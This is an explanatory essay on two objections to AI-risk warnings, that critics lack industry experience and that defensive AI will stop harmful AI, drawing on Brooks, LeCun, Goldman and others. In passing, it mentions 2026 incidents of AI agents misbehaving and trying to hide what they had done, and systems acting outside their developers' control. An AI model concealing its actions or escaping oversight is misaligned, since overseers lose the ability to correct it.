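# Two objections to AI-risk warnings: that their authors lack industry experience, and that good AI will stop bad AI

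## The two arguments and the debate they belong to

Since about 2014, scientists, philosophers and company heads have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm on a very large scale, and some of them have proposed laws to limit how companies build and release it. Others, many of them AI researchers and engineers, have answered that the warnings are exaggerated or the proposed laws misguided. Two of their common objections are that the people giving the warnings lack industry experience and that good AI will stop bad AI.

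The **experience objection** holds that a claim about AI risk or policy deserves less weight if its author has not built or run AI systems that people use. On this view, running such a system teaches a person which failures happen and what it takes to repair them, and people without that knowledge will misjudge both the danger and the remedy. Suppose a university lecturer proposes that every customer-service chatbot pass a government test before release. An engineer who maintains one for an insurance company might reply that the lecturer has never had to keep a chatbot working, and so does not know that most of its faults appear only once customers start using it.

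Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot and Rethink Robotics, raised the first objection in July 2017, days after the entrepreneur Elon Musk had called for AI regulation. He told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that people who warn about AI risk "share a common thread: they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". He added that those who do work in the field know how hard it is to get anything running as a product, as Axios reported in *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who rejects the objection, later listed it as "AI Safety Researchers are Non-Coders" in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of sceptical arguments.

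The **defence argument** holds that beneficial AI systems will prevent or contain the harm done by bad ones. People who make it can grant that harmful AI will appear, through malice or error, because they expect defenders to have AI as well. For example, a fraudster might use AI to write thousands of convincing messages that seem to come from a bank, while the mail provider's own AI filter blocks most of them before anyone reads them. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made the much stronger claim in 2019 that a machine designed only to neutralise an evil superintelligent one would win every time, given similar computing resources (transcribed in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*). The technologist Ramez Naam, who spent thirteen years at Microsoft, makes a more moderate case in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). He wants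 many competing AI models that check one another, with broad access for defenders, though he expects software intrusions to get worse in the near term.

### Basic concepts

AI safety research looks for ways to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to reliably pursue what its designers or users intend, including in situations it did not encounter in training. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, notes in its glossary that the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, a community or society as a whole, and that these can conflict. A system that does whatever its user wants is aligned with that user, which makes it dangerous if the user is a criminal.

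AI policy work deals with the rules and institutions around the technology, such as testing requirements, legal liability and agreements between states. A safety researcher might ask whether a test can detect a model's ability to break into computer networks, while a policy researcher would ask who should run the test and what a company should have to do if its model fails. Plenty of people do both, but the skills differ, and so does the kind of industry experience that might help.

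A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable current AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A deployed system is an AI system that people or organisations are using in practice, as opposed to one in a laboratory test. The boundary is not always clear, since some of the worst incidents of 2026 began while companies were still evaluating their systems, yet harmed outsiders. The essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026 by writers who had long expected AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies, concedes that their original work paid too little attention to risks of this kind. Operational experience, the knowledge a person gains by running a deployed system, therefore covers only some of the situations in which things have gone wrong.

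AI systems can cause harm through misuse, when a person or group uses them to do harm on purpose, or through loss of control, when a system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it. The same event, such as a break-in at a company's servers, can be either, depending on whether anyone intended it. Better alignment with a developer's intentions helps directly against loss of control, but it helps against misuse only to the extent that the system refuses harmful requests and users cannot get around the refusal.

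Writers use the second term in different ways. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control scenario" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. That definition excludes an incident that a company stops after a few days. Writers on the 2026 incidents mostly use the wider sense, so readers who see the phrase in a headline should check which sense the author means.

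An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Once copies circulate, the developer cannot recall them or watch what people do with them. This matters for the defence argument because a small hospital and the gang trying to extort money from it can download the same model.

### The people the critics have in mind

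People who warn about AI have had very different careers, and the experience objection fits some of them far better than others. Critics who raise it often treat them as a single group.

The objection about industry experience fits philosophers and independent writers best. Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014, is a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, is an independent theorist. But Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked at Microsoft and Google before he turned to AI risk, according to Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. Working at a software company is different from running a deployed AI system. Soares argues that ordinary software experience carries over badly to AI, because a programmer can usually trace a fault in a normal program to something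 in the code, but nobody can do the same with the enormous quantity of numbers that training adjusts inside a modern AI model.

The celebrities Brooks had in mind in 2017 are an odder case. He was answering Musk, whose company ran a deployed AI system, the self-driving system on its Teslas. Brooks even suggested talking about regulating that system in the same appearance. So "does not work in AI" and "has never run a deployed AI system" are different complaints, and one can apply to a person when the other doesn't. People who warn about AI risk also accuse their opponents of not understanding AI. Musk said this of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, in the same month that Brooks said it of Musk (AIwire, 2017).

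University computer scientists such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio at Montréal have spent their careers on AI methods, so they clearly work in AI. A critic can still argue that knowing how a system learns is different from knowing how it behaves with millions of customers, and that few professors have been responsible for a commercial service.

Policy academics come from law, economics and political science as well as computing, and many are open to the objection on two counts, since they have neither built AI models nor run them. The contributor list of the *International AI Safety Report* is a fair example of how work is divided in this field. The writers are affiliated with universities, research institutes and non-profit organisations, or describe themselves as independent; none lists a frontier developer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among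 the eighteen industry reviewers. A critic could complain that the people with operational experience only commented on drafts, but their comments make it harder to claim that the report was written without any knowledge of industry. The list also gives current affiliations, and shows little about where the writers worked before.

The objection about industry experience fails almost entirely against safety staff inside the companies. Evan Hubinger is responsible for making Anthropic's systems safe, and Jacob Coxon worked on safety at both Anthropic and OpenAI before he resigned. Both warned in September 2026 that AI could kill large numbers of people or everyone, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Making AI safer is not impossible*. Sceptics usually discount these warnings by alleging a commercial motive instead. They say that talk of terrible power advertises the product or invites rules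 that shut out smaller competitors.

### A short chronology

In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a warning about AI that might escape human control, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recounts. Brooks replied that year in an essay on his company's website, which Motherboard summarised as advice to "chill". In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng reputedly likened the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, denied that experts saw a threat from superintelligent AI, and Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered him in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Brooks made his remarks about Musk in July 2017. His generalisation was too broad even then, because Russell had taken part in both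 the 2014 and 2016 exchanges.

On 26 September 2019, Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. It set off the online debate with Russell and Bengio that The Next Web (2019) covered on 10 October.

The next phase began in March 2023 with an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. That May, leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By September 2026 frontier developers were reporting serious incidents with their own systems, and Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had all called for slower development.

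### Why the two arguments belong together

Both arguments draw on the history of engineering, in which people find faults in use and then fix them. In the 2019 debate, LeCun gave the standard examples that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. People who raise the experience objection conclude from this history that we should trust those who have found and fixed the faults. People who make the defence argument expect repair to keep up with damage, with AI now doing much of the repair. The computer scientist Michael Littman drew a further conclusion about timing in a 2015 interview, quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023). He said that designing specific protections against a general AI that nobody yet understands is like trying to engineer airbags before anyone has thought of cars.

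Finding and fixing failures works only if the early ones are small enough to survive, somebody notices them, and engineers can remove the cause, or at least block its effects, before the next and larger failure. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also quote, thinks the first condition is likely to hold, because AI systems will probably fail in lesser ways before they fail in ways that could end humanity, and people will learn from those failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how a future system will fail or how quickly its abilities will grow. Soares's point about debugging applies to the last condition, since a developer who cannot locate a fault may only be able to suppress its symptoms.

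The events of 2026 give some support to Shah's expectation. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view* points out that the public learned about the misbehaving agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. But its authors also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The companies had more operational experience than almost anybody, so their failure to take those precautions suggests that such experience does not guarantee good judgement.

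For all they share, the arguments are logically independent. One is about how much weight a speaker deserves and the other is about what will happen in the world. A scheme from Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, makes the difference easy to see. He asks readers to put probabilities on four separate claims. Claim A is that AI of a sufficiently dangerous kind becomes possible. B is that someone then deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic, and C that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is that existing defensive measures protect us even so. B, C and D all assume that society makes no relevant change to its structure or regulation. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then

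P(A) × P(B or C, given A) × (1 − P(D)),

where P(D) is the chance that the defences hold once the rest has happened. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first two factors are each one half. If the defences have a 90% chance of holding, the result is 2.5%. If they have an even chance, it is 12.5%.

The defence argument is a claim about the last factor. It goes somewhat further than Bengio's D because its supporters count on future defensive systems as well as existing ones. The experience objection is a reason to distrust the numbers a particular person puts into the formula, and does not correspond to any factor in it. Those numbers could be too low as easily as too high.

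A reader can therefore accept either argument without the other. A network engineer might think that professors misunderstand how AI products fail, yet expect attackers with AI to overwhelm the defenders. A philosopher might consider a speaker's job history irrelevant and still expect defensive AI to win. Holding both arguments is harder to justify, because the strong form of the defence argument is itself a forecast about machines that nobody has built or run. If lack of operational experience counts against a prediction of disaster from superintelligent AI, it also counts against LeCun's prediction of certain victory over such AI. LeCun himself said in the 2019 exchange that the two sides were "arguing about the sex of angels" until there was some visible path to autonomous systems of real intelligence.

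## The objection that the authors have never run the systems they write about

A critic who says an author lacks experience with AI may mean that the author does not write code, has no research training, has never turned research into a product, or has never had to keep a service running for customers. A person can have one of these kinds of experience and lack another. In 2015 Naam remarked that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates had all expressed concern about "killer AI" without being experts in the field, as Polhemus noted in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (2015). Gates was not an AI researcher, but as co-founder of Microsoft he knew far more about selling and supporting software than most AI professors do. So we need to know which kind of experience is missing before deciding how much the objection matters.

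### Four complaints about experience

Yampolskiy's catalogue includes the objection that many leading safety researchers do not program and so cannot judge the risk. He names nobody who holds this view, but he cites a web page that compares people's predictions about the speed of AI progress with their years of work in commercial software. That suggests the critics care about professional software experience, not just the ability to program.

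LeCun made research training the test in April 2023, around the time of a public dispute with Yudkowsky on Twitter. He wrote that nobody becomes a scientist without learning techniques that guard against self-deception, and that people learn these by doing a PhD, satisfying an adviser and getting papers through peer review. Yudkowsky has no doctorate. LeCun did not make clear whether he thought people could learn the same habits another way. His test also concerns scientific training in general, so a well-published scientist in an unrelated field, such as marine biology, would pass it.

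Brooks has made more than one version of this objection. In a November 2014 essay, republished by Robohub as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, he objected to warnings from "high profile people who are in tech but not AI". In 2017, in remarks about Musk that Axios reported, he added the test of whether someone has got AI to work as a product, which many university researchers in the field have never had to do. In *The Myth Buster*, a later interview that his company Robust.AI republished, Newsweek presented Brooks's own authority in similar terms, describing him as a pioneer with decades of experience building real-world applications.

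Shipping a product is still different from looking after it. An engineer can finish a system, move to another job and leave colleagues to handle the complaints. Brooks comes close to this last version of the objection when he says, in an interview quoted in *Best thing I read this week* (2025), that people are drawn to the flashy demo, which "doesn't deal with the real environment". He was talking about robots and self-driving cars. A critic who applies the point to policy writers would say that they have never answered an angry customer, repaired a system after an incident or worked out how to comply with a new rule. Some of the critics may fail this demanding test too. LeCun was chief AI scientist for Meta's fundamental research team (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026), but that title is little evidence of whether he ever handled an incident.

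Littman's comparison with designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars is a separate objection that doesn't depend on anyone's career. He thought nobody could have the relevant experience, because nobody had built a general AI. He limited the point to specific safety mechanisms. "Raising awareness and scoping out possibilities is fine", he said in the passage that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. He gave a fuller version two years later in Jeff Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (jefftk, 2017), where he said that people who work on AI risk make deductions that are consistent with each other but not tested against the world. He thought such work probably wasn't progress, since nobody could tell whether it was.

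### The argument premise by premise

To get from any of these complaints to a conclusion about a particular claim, a critic needs some further premises. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The author lacks experience E.
2. Judging claim C well requires the knowledge that people gain from E.
3. The author has not gained that knowledge by another route.
4. So the author's word for C deserves less weight.

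The conclusion is reasonable if the three premises are true. Critics usually state the first, which anyone can check by reading a biography, and leave the audience to assume the other two.

The complaint about code doesn't support premise 2, and Yampolskiy attacks it there. He replies that people don't have to work in a laboratory to understand the danger of a pandemic caused by a biological weapon. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only programmers can have an opinion about AI risk. But the comparison is more favourable to him than it first appears, because people outside laboratories can learn about pandemics from centuries of records, and no such record exists for general AI. Premise 3 is therefore harder to rebut. The comparison also covers only the danger, not the remedy. Someone with no laboratory experience can see that a virus might kill millions and still write a decontamination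 procedure that the staff can't follow.

LeCun's test depends heavily on premise 3. He is right that clever people fool themselves and need something to stop them, but a doctorate and peer review are only one way to do that, and not a very reliable one. Brooks, who has been both an author and an editor, calls peer review "far from perfect". He thinks reviewers are hard on all revolutionary ideas because most of them are wrong, although a determined author can get a good one through after some years. The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel has hired students with no first-author publications because he considers paper acceptance a very noisy measure of a researcher's worth. In *Throwback Thursday*, he advises reading the papers instead.

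Journals can also reject a paper without peer review. In an episode of the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), an academic describes a paper he wrote with Klaus Prettner on economic growth and existential risk from AI. He says audiences at conferences and seminars received it well, but journals rejected it seven times without sending it to reviewers. These rejections are weak evidence about the paper's quality, since no reviewer had assessed it.

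The complaint about products has better support, much of it from Brooks. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015), an essay for the website Edge, warns against inferring a general ability from one good performance. We can safely assume that a person who can translate a contract from German knows what a contract is, but the same assumption about a program may be wrong. Brooks's example in 2014 was the Roomba, his former company's robot vacuum cleaner. When its sensors detect dirt rattling in the airflow, it circles the spot until the noise drops below a set level, which looks purposeful. But it treats a person as just another obstacle and has no concept of a house. Its builders know where its abilities stop, but an onlooker could easily guess wrong.

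That supports premise 2 for claims about existing machines. But Brooks undermines his own case on when more capable machines will arrive. In Robohub's version of the essay, he describes a review in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would appear, and found no difference between experts' predictions and other people's. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". If so, experience gives nobody an advantage in making such forecasts. Yet elsewhere in the essay he predicted that an AI capable of deliberate malice would most likely take centuries, and called worrying about it a waste of time.

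Littman's argument has the same difficulty. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he put the chance that a human-level AI would improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within five years at "epsilon", meaning practically zero. He gave 1% over the same period for a machine running at human speed with a fast internet connection. Both forecasts concern machines that he considered too poorly understood for anyone to make safe. He acknowledged that surveys of this kind reveal more about the researchers' state of mind than about the future.

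The complaint about customers and incidents is strongest on premise 2 when the claim is about a practical rule, because whether such a rule works depends on what happens inside companies. It is weakest on premise 3, because a law professor can interview the people who run AI services, read published accounts of failures, or write the proposal with an engineer. Companies keep many of the relevant records private, which makes these things harder to do, but a critic still has to find out whether the author did any of them.

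### What running a system can teach

The best argument for the objection is that some knowledge seldom reaches the research literature. Littman gave Kaufman a modest example from research. Working with deep learning had made him less impressed by it, because when he tried to replicate results, he often found that they depended on many settings being in just the right range. A reader of the original papers might not know this. Someone who runs a commercial service would have many more chances to make such discoveries, and about things that matter to policy.

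A researcher might test the insurance company's chatbot from the previous section on a list of sensible questions about policies, but real customers paste in entire medical letters, switch languages halfway through a sentence and try to talk the chatbot into promising a payout. As a precaution, the company might add a filter that stops any conversation about suicide, and then get complaints from widows who can't find out whether a life policy will pay. The engineer then has to relax the filter and check that the chatbot still responds properly to a customer who is in danger. If the chatbot answers a repeated question differently each time, even reproducing the original fault may take days.

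An author who has never seen this might describe a safeguard as though a company could switch it on and leave it alone. They might also underestimate the cost of a rule or overlook the harm it would do. But someone who has never watched customers get around a safeguard may trust it too much, so a lack of experience does not always lead to exaggerated warnings.

Experience also has limits that the people who have it may overlook. They learn most about frequent faults, because those are the ones they see and fix. Suppose an engineer has run systems for ten years without a disaster. If the chance of disaster were p every year, the chance of ten years without one would be (1 − p)¹⁰, which is still 5% when p is about 26%. By the usual 5% standard, the engineer's record cannot rule out a yearly risk of one in four. Ten such years are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about rare events and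 weaker still about systems that differ from the ones the engineer ran.

### An example: reporting incidents within 24 hours

Suppose the lecturer who wanted chatbots tested before release also proposes that any company running a public chatbot must report every safety incident to a regulator within 24 hours. Other fields already have similar deadlines. European data-protection law, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data after learning of it.

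Suppose the insurer's chatbot has a million conversations a day and 100 of them contain something harmful, such as advice to stop taking a medicine. The insurer has a filter that catches 99% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the engineer would worry about. On an ordinary day the filter flags 99 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is real. If each flag takes five minutes to check, the insurer needs about 840 hours of checking a day, or 105 people working eight-hour shifts.

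The burden depends mainly on what the rule counts as an incident. If every flag counts, the regulator receives about 10,000 reports a day, nearly all of them worthless. Counting only confirmed cases reduces that to 99, though the insurer still has to check every flag to find them. Counting only cases of serious harm to a customer might produce one report a month. But the insurer may first hear of the harm weeks after the conversation, from a relative, so the deadline has to run from when the insurer finds out.

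The engineer would probably spot these problems immediately. The lecturer could do the arithmetic just as well, and perhaps better if the subject is statistics, but would first have to find out how often customers run into trouble, how often the filter misfires, and how long a check takes. Without those numbers, the lecturer's claim that 24 hours is practical deserves less trust, but this reason for doubt goes away if the lecturer has spent a month with the insurer's review team.

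The proposal also contains claims that the engineer is no better placed than the lecturer to judge. The lecturer may believe that companies will delay bad news unless the law stops them, but a scholar of regulation might know more than the engineer about how organisations behave. The lecturer may also believe that the public is entitled to know about serious failures, which is a question of values. The engineer also works for a company that would have to pay for the reports, so there is reason to ask for the figures behind any complaint about cost.

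The lecturer could use those figures to improve the rule, perhaps by asking for a short notice within 24 hours of learning about serious harm and a full account a month later. If the engineer says only that the lecturer has never run a chatbot, the lecturer doesn't learn what to change.

### Discounting a claim and refuting it

To discount a claim is to give less weight to the fact that a particular person believes it. To refute it is to show that it is false. The experience objection can only do the first, and a little probability theory shows how little that can amount to. When someone asserts a claim C, a reader should update as follows:

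odds of C afterwards = odds of C before × P(speaker asserts C, if C is true) / P(speaker asserts C, if C is false).

Suppose the reader starts by giving C a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. A well-informed speaker might be four times as likely to assert C if it is true as if it is false, which would raise the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. For a poorly informed speaker the ratio might be only 1.2, which would raise the reader's estimate to about 23%. If the speaker knows nothing, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 20%. To justify an estimate below 20%, the critic would need to show more than ignorance: that this speaker is more likely to assert C when it is false than when it is true.

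An author's career matters much less when readers can check the author's reasons for themselves than when the author's word is the only evidence. An exchange from 2016 is an example. LeCun had written on Facebook that an AI takeover would require a series of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no off switch and no brakes. This is a much better use of engineering experience than asking about someone's doctorate, because it gives a reason to think that the danger is small.

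In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Luke Muehlhauser (2016), a research analyst who had formerly run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that LeCun had described a malevolent machine, whereas the people giving warnings were worried about harmful side effects. He quoted Russell's explanation that if a system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often improve those k by pushing the others, including some that people care about, to extreme values. For instance, a system that places ambulances to minimise the average response time might leave a remote village with no cover, because nobody had included the longest wait in the objective.

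A reader can assess that argument without knowing whether Muehlhauser has ever built anything. Experience does matter for the next question, whether engineers would notice the neglected village before anyone died, and LeCun might well know more about that than Muehlhauser.

After debating Eliezer Yudkowsky in August 2023, George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, tried to find the fact on which they disagreed rather than dismiss Yudkowsky as someone who had never shipped a product. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), he thought it was probably whether future AIs will resemble formal systems or remain inscrutable tables of numbers. Unlike Yudkowsky, Hotz also thinks that two superintelligent AIs could not reliably cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both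 betray than if both cooperate.

In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel says that very few sceptical experts had examined the classic arguments for AI risk in such detail, going through them point by point and writing down where they disagreed. He did so himself and found that many of the arguments relied on vague concepts, such as "optimisation power", and on toy thought experiments. If he is right, the arguments are weak regardless of whether the people making them have run AI systems.

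The AI researcher David Krueger writes in *Facing AI extinction* that he had heard the arguments for extinction risk before 2012 but assumed AI researchers had good reasons not to worry. That was a sensible assumption for a newcomer. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the reasons were mostly cultural and historical. Researchers had been disappointed by earlier waves of hype, had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and were "too quick to dismiss outsiders as ignorant". He found that many of them did not know the arguments themselves. This is one man's experience, and he had come to share the outsiders' concern, so we can't infer from it how common such ignorance is. It does show why people should stop deferring to experts once they can examine the reasons themselves. In Merion West's interview *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, Krueger added that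 he thinks the underlying problem is probably more social than technical. If so, technical experience gives less of an advantage than premise 2 assumes.

### When the discount is fair

The discount is fair when the claim depends on practical knowledge, the author offers little besides their own judgement, and nothing suggests that they learned the facts another way. It would be fair, for example, if the lecturer confidently stated that 24-hour reports would cost companies almost nothing. A fair critic also says what the author got wrong, or at least what the missing experience would have taught them, so that the author can reply. The discount should end if the author produces good evidence.

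The objection becomes a personal attack when a critic uses it to avoid reasons the author has already given, or applies it to everything the author says. Musk, who warns about AI, made this kind of attack in 2017 when he called Zuckerberg's understanding of AI "limited", a remark quoted in Samuelson's *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). That remark doesn't help anyone decide whether AI is dangerous, and neither does Zuckerberg's earlier description of people who spread fear about AI as "pretty irresponsible".

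Another sign of unfairness is that the critic asks only opponents for experience. Yampolskiy comes close to this. He rejects the demand that safety researchers write code, but he also says that a lack of formal training should count heavily against public intellectuals who comment on AI safety, and compares them with business executives or lawyers who have opinions about cancer. He says the same of AI researchers who have not specialised in safety, arguing that an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put emergency exits. One can defend both positions by saying that safety research is the relevant expertise and coding is not. But oncologists have treated patients and seen who recovered. Nobody has ever made a superintelligent machine safe, so a sceptic could reasonably ask what the specialists' training has taught them about doing so.

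People with industry experience often have a financial interest. Yampolskiy points out that a developer's salary, shares and reputation may depend on AI remaining free of regulation, and recalls how long tobacco companies insisted that cigarettes were safe. When Brooks told everyone in 2014 to relax, Motherboard noted that his company was developing a robot that could put people out of work. Such an interest is also only a reason to give Brooks's word less weight, and has no bearing on whether a Roomba can recognise a person.

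Experienced people disagree with one another, so agreeing on who has experience would still leave some disputes open. In July 2017, one researcher in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* thought Musk was worrying about the wrong machines but agreed with him that governments should start regulating AI immediately, beginning with biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. Bart Selman, a Cornell professor who had worked at Bell Labs, warned in The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) that researchers were building very powerful systems whose impact they could not understand.

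Brooks and Musk were still arguing in February 2026, this time about humanoid robots. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot says Elon...* that Brooks dismissed Musk's plans for them as "pure fantasy thinking". Both men have led companies that sold autonomous machines to customers, so neither can settle the dispute by citing his experience. In the passages of the article that Briefly reproduces, Brooks argues that companies are training the robots on videos of people performing tasks, although a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch and engineers have no comparable store of touch data. He also suspects that university researchers would make faster progress with a fifth of the money, which is striking because he once criticized people for not having worked at product level. He may well be right about touch, and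 iRobot's bankruptcy, which the headline mentions, is not evidence either way.

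## Which kinds of expertise bear on which claims

Most people who follow the dispute between Brooks and Musk have never built a robot, and they have to decide which of two experienced men to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably prefer one expert to another without first becoming an expert.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

Goldman defines an expert in a field as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about it, more than the vast majority of people have, and the skill to work out true answers to new questions. A job title isn't part of the definition. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and what leading researchers think of it but may have drawn the wrong conclusions. Many people on both sides of the AI debate are experts in the weaker sense. We can't yet tell who is an expert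 on AI catastrophe in the stronger sense, because we don't know who is right.

A novice can judge experts by their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what third parties think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their record of being right. Goldman groups work experience with degrees and professional accreditation, as a sign that other people have judged someone competent. Critics who raise the experience objection often treat experience as a record of being right, but an engineer may have run insurance chatbots for ten years without making any recorded predictions.

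Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence, and that novices can check them without being able to do the expert's work. Few people today could calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who can't follow the calculations can still recognise the skill. Similarly, a customer can tell whether a technician has fixed the air conditioning.

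People who run AI systems can earn trust through a record of correct predictions. If an engineer repeatedly predicts which change will stop a company's chatbot from inventing refund policies, and is right, even colleagues who aren't engineers can see that the engineer knows the system. Someone who forecasts a catastrophe within ten years can't build a record on that question, because nobody can score the forecast until the ten years are over or the catastrophe has happened.

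Novices can also watch experts argue. Goldman thinks that if one speaker answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, listeners have some evidence that the first knows more, even if they can't judge the answers. He warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are, so a confident performance on a podcast is weak evidence.

### Experience without credentials

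The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans give the experience objection more support in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). The paper is about who should contribute to technical decisions once we stop assuming that only qualified scientists can. Its main example, from a study by Brian Wynne, is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, after radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster landed on their hills. The farmers knew how their sheep lived and how rainwater behaved on the hills, and they had farmed near a nuclear plant for decades. Collins and Evans conclude that the farmers' relevant knowledge was in some respects better than the government scientists', but the scientists were reluctant to take the farmers' advice.

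Collins and Evans say that the farmers had contributory expertise, which is enough knowledge of a field to add something to it. Interactional expertise is enough knowledge to hold an interesting conversation with people in the field and analyse what they do, but not to do the work oneself. A sociologist who spends years among physicists may acquire it. Referred expertise is what a person gains in one field and applies indirectly in another. The head of a large physics project may never have done most of the work it involves, but experience in a related science helps in managing the people who do it.

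By this account, the engineer who runs the insurer's chatbot has contributory expertise on how it fails, with or without a degree. The claims handlers who clear up its mistakes may have some too, although they have never built or run an AI system. The lecturer who proposed the 24-hour reporting rule could gain interactional expertise by working alongside the insurer's staff. The two groups can combine their knowledge as long as one of them has interactional expertise, so the lecturer can learn from the engineers even if no engineer studies law. But a couple of interviews probably wouldn't be enough. Collins and Evans admit that some sociologists of science never learned enough about certain fields to be satisfied with their own analysis.

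Collins and Evans's account is less helpful to critics who rely on general scientific standing. They argue that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialisms, and they group scientists with the general public on those questions. They also think that people outside a specialism become certain of its results more easily than those inside, because outsiders hear simplified accounts. This could explain both an engineer's certainty that AI deception is a fantasy and a literature professor's certainty that AI will kill us.

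People who watch a test can also draw the wrong conclusion from it. In July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train into a flask for transporting spent nuclear fuel, and its chairman told television viewers that the result should convince them the flasks were safe. Other experts pointed out that the test left out the wheels of the wagon carrying the flask, which could have made the impact worse, and the rails beyond the point of impact, which could have pierced the flask. Someone who sees an AI model refuse a dozen dangerous requests in a company's demonstration can be misled in the same way, since only a person who knows how users get around refusals can say which requests are missing.

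Collins and Evans distinguish technical knowledge from the right to a say in a decision. If London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms and kept the farmers on as managers, the financiers would have gained an owner's rights, but the expertise about the sheep would have stayed with the farmers. Similarly, customers have a stake in whether the insurer reports its chatbot's failures, even if they know nothing about how the chatbot works.

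Long practice isn't enough to make someone an expert, since astrologers have plenty of it. Collins and Evans admit that they have almost nothing to say about which fields deserve recognition. They suggest only that the knowledge should be continuous with that of the scientists already working on the question. Sceptics such as Littman doubt that anyone can make progress in theoretical work on future AI, and Collins and Evans give no way to settle whether they are right.

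### Judging outside one's field

Nathan Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they are not. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne requires an expert to have both enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it.

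Many questions, which Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, belong to more than one field. Explaining the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes evidence from palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. An expert in one of these fields who answers confidently may be trespassing on the others without noticing.

Trespassers can defend themselves by arguing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences rarely succeed. He challenges the last by citing research on children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street, but couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school. Skills sometimes carry over in part. When historians and high-school students interpreted documents about a battle in the American Revolution,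 specialists in American history did best, but the other historians did better than the students. A software engineer who turns to AI safety may likewise do better than most people but worse than the specialists.

Ballantyne's account supports the engineer who tells the lecturer not to guess what it costs to review chatbot conversations. The same objection applies to the engineer who declares that a liability law would never stand up in court. Ballantyne recommends that trespassers learn the other field, work with somebody from it, or narrow their question. They can also make their claims conditional. The lecturer should not assert that a check takes five minutes, but can say how many reviewers the insurer would need if it did.

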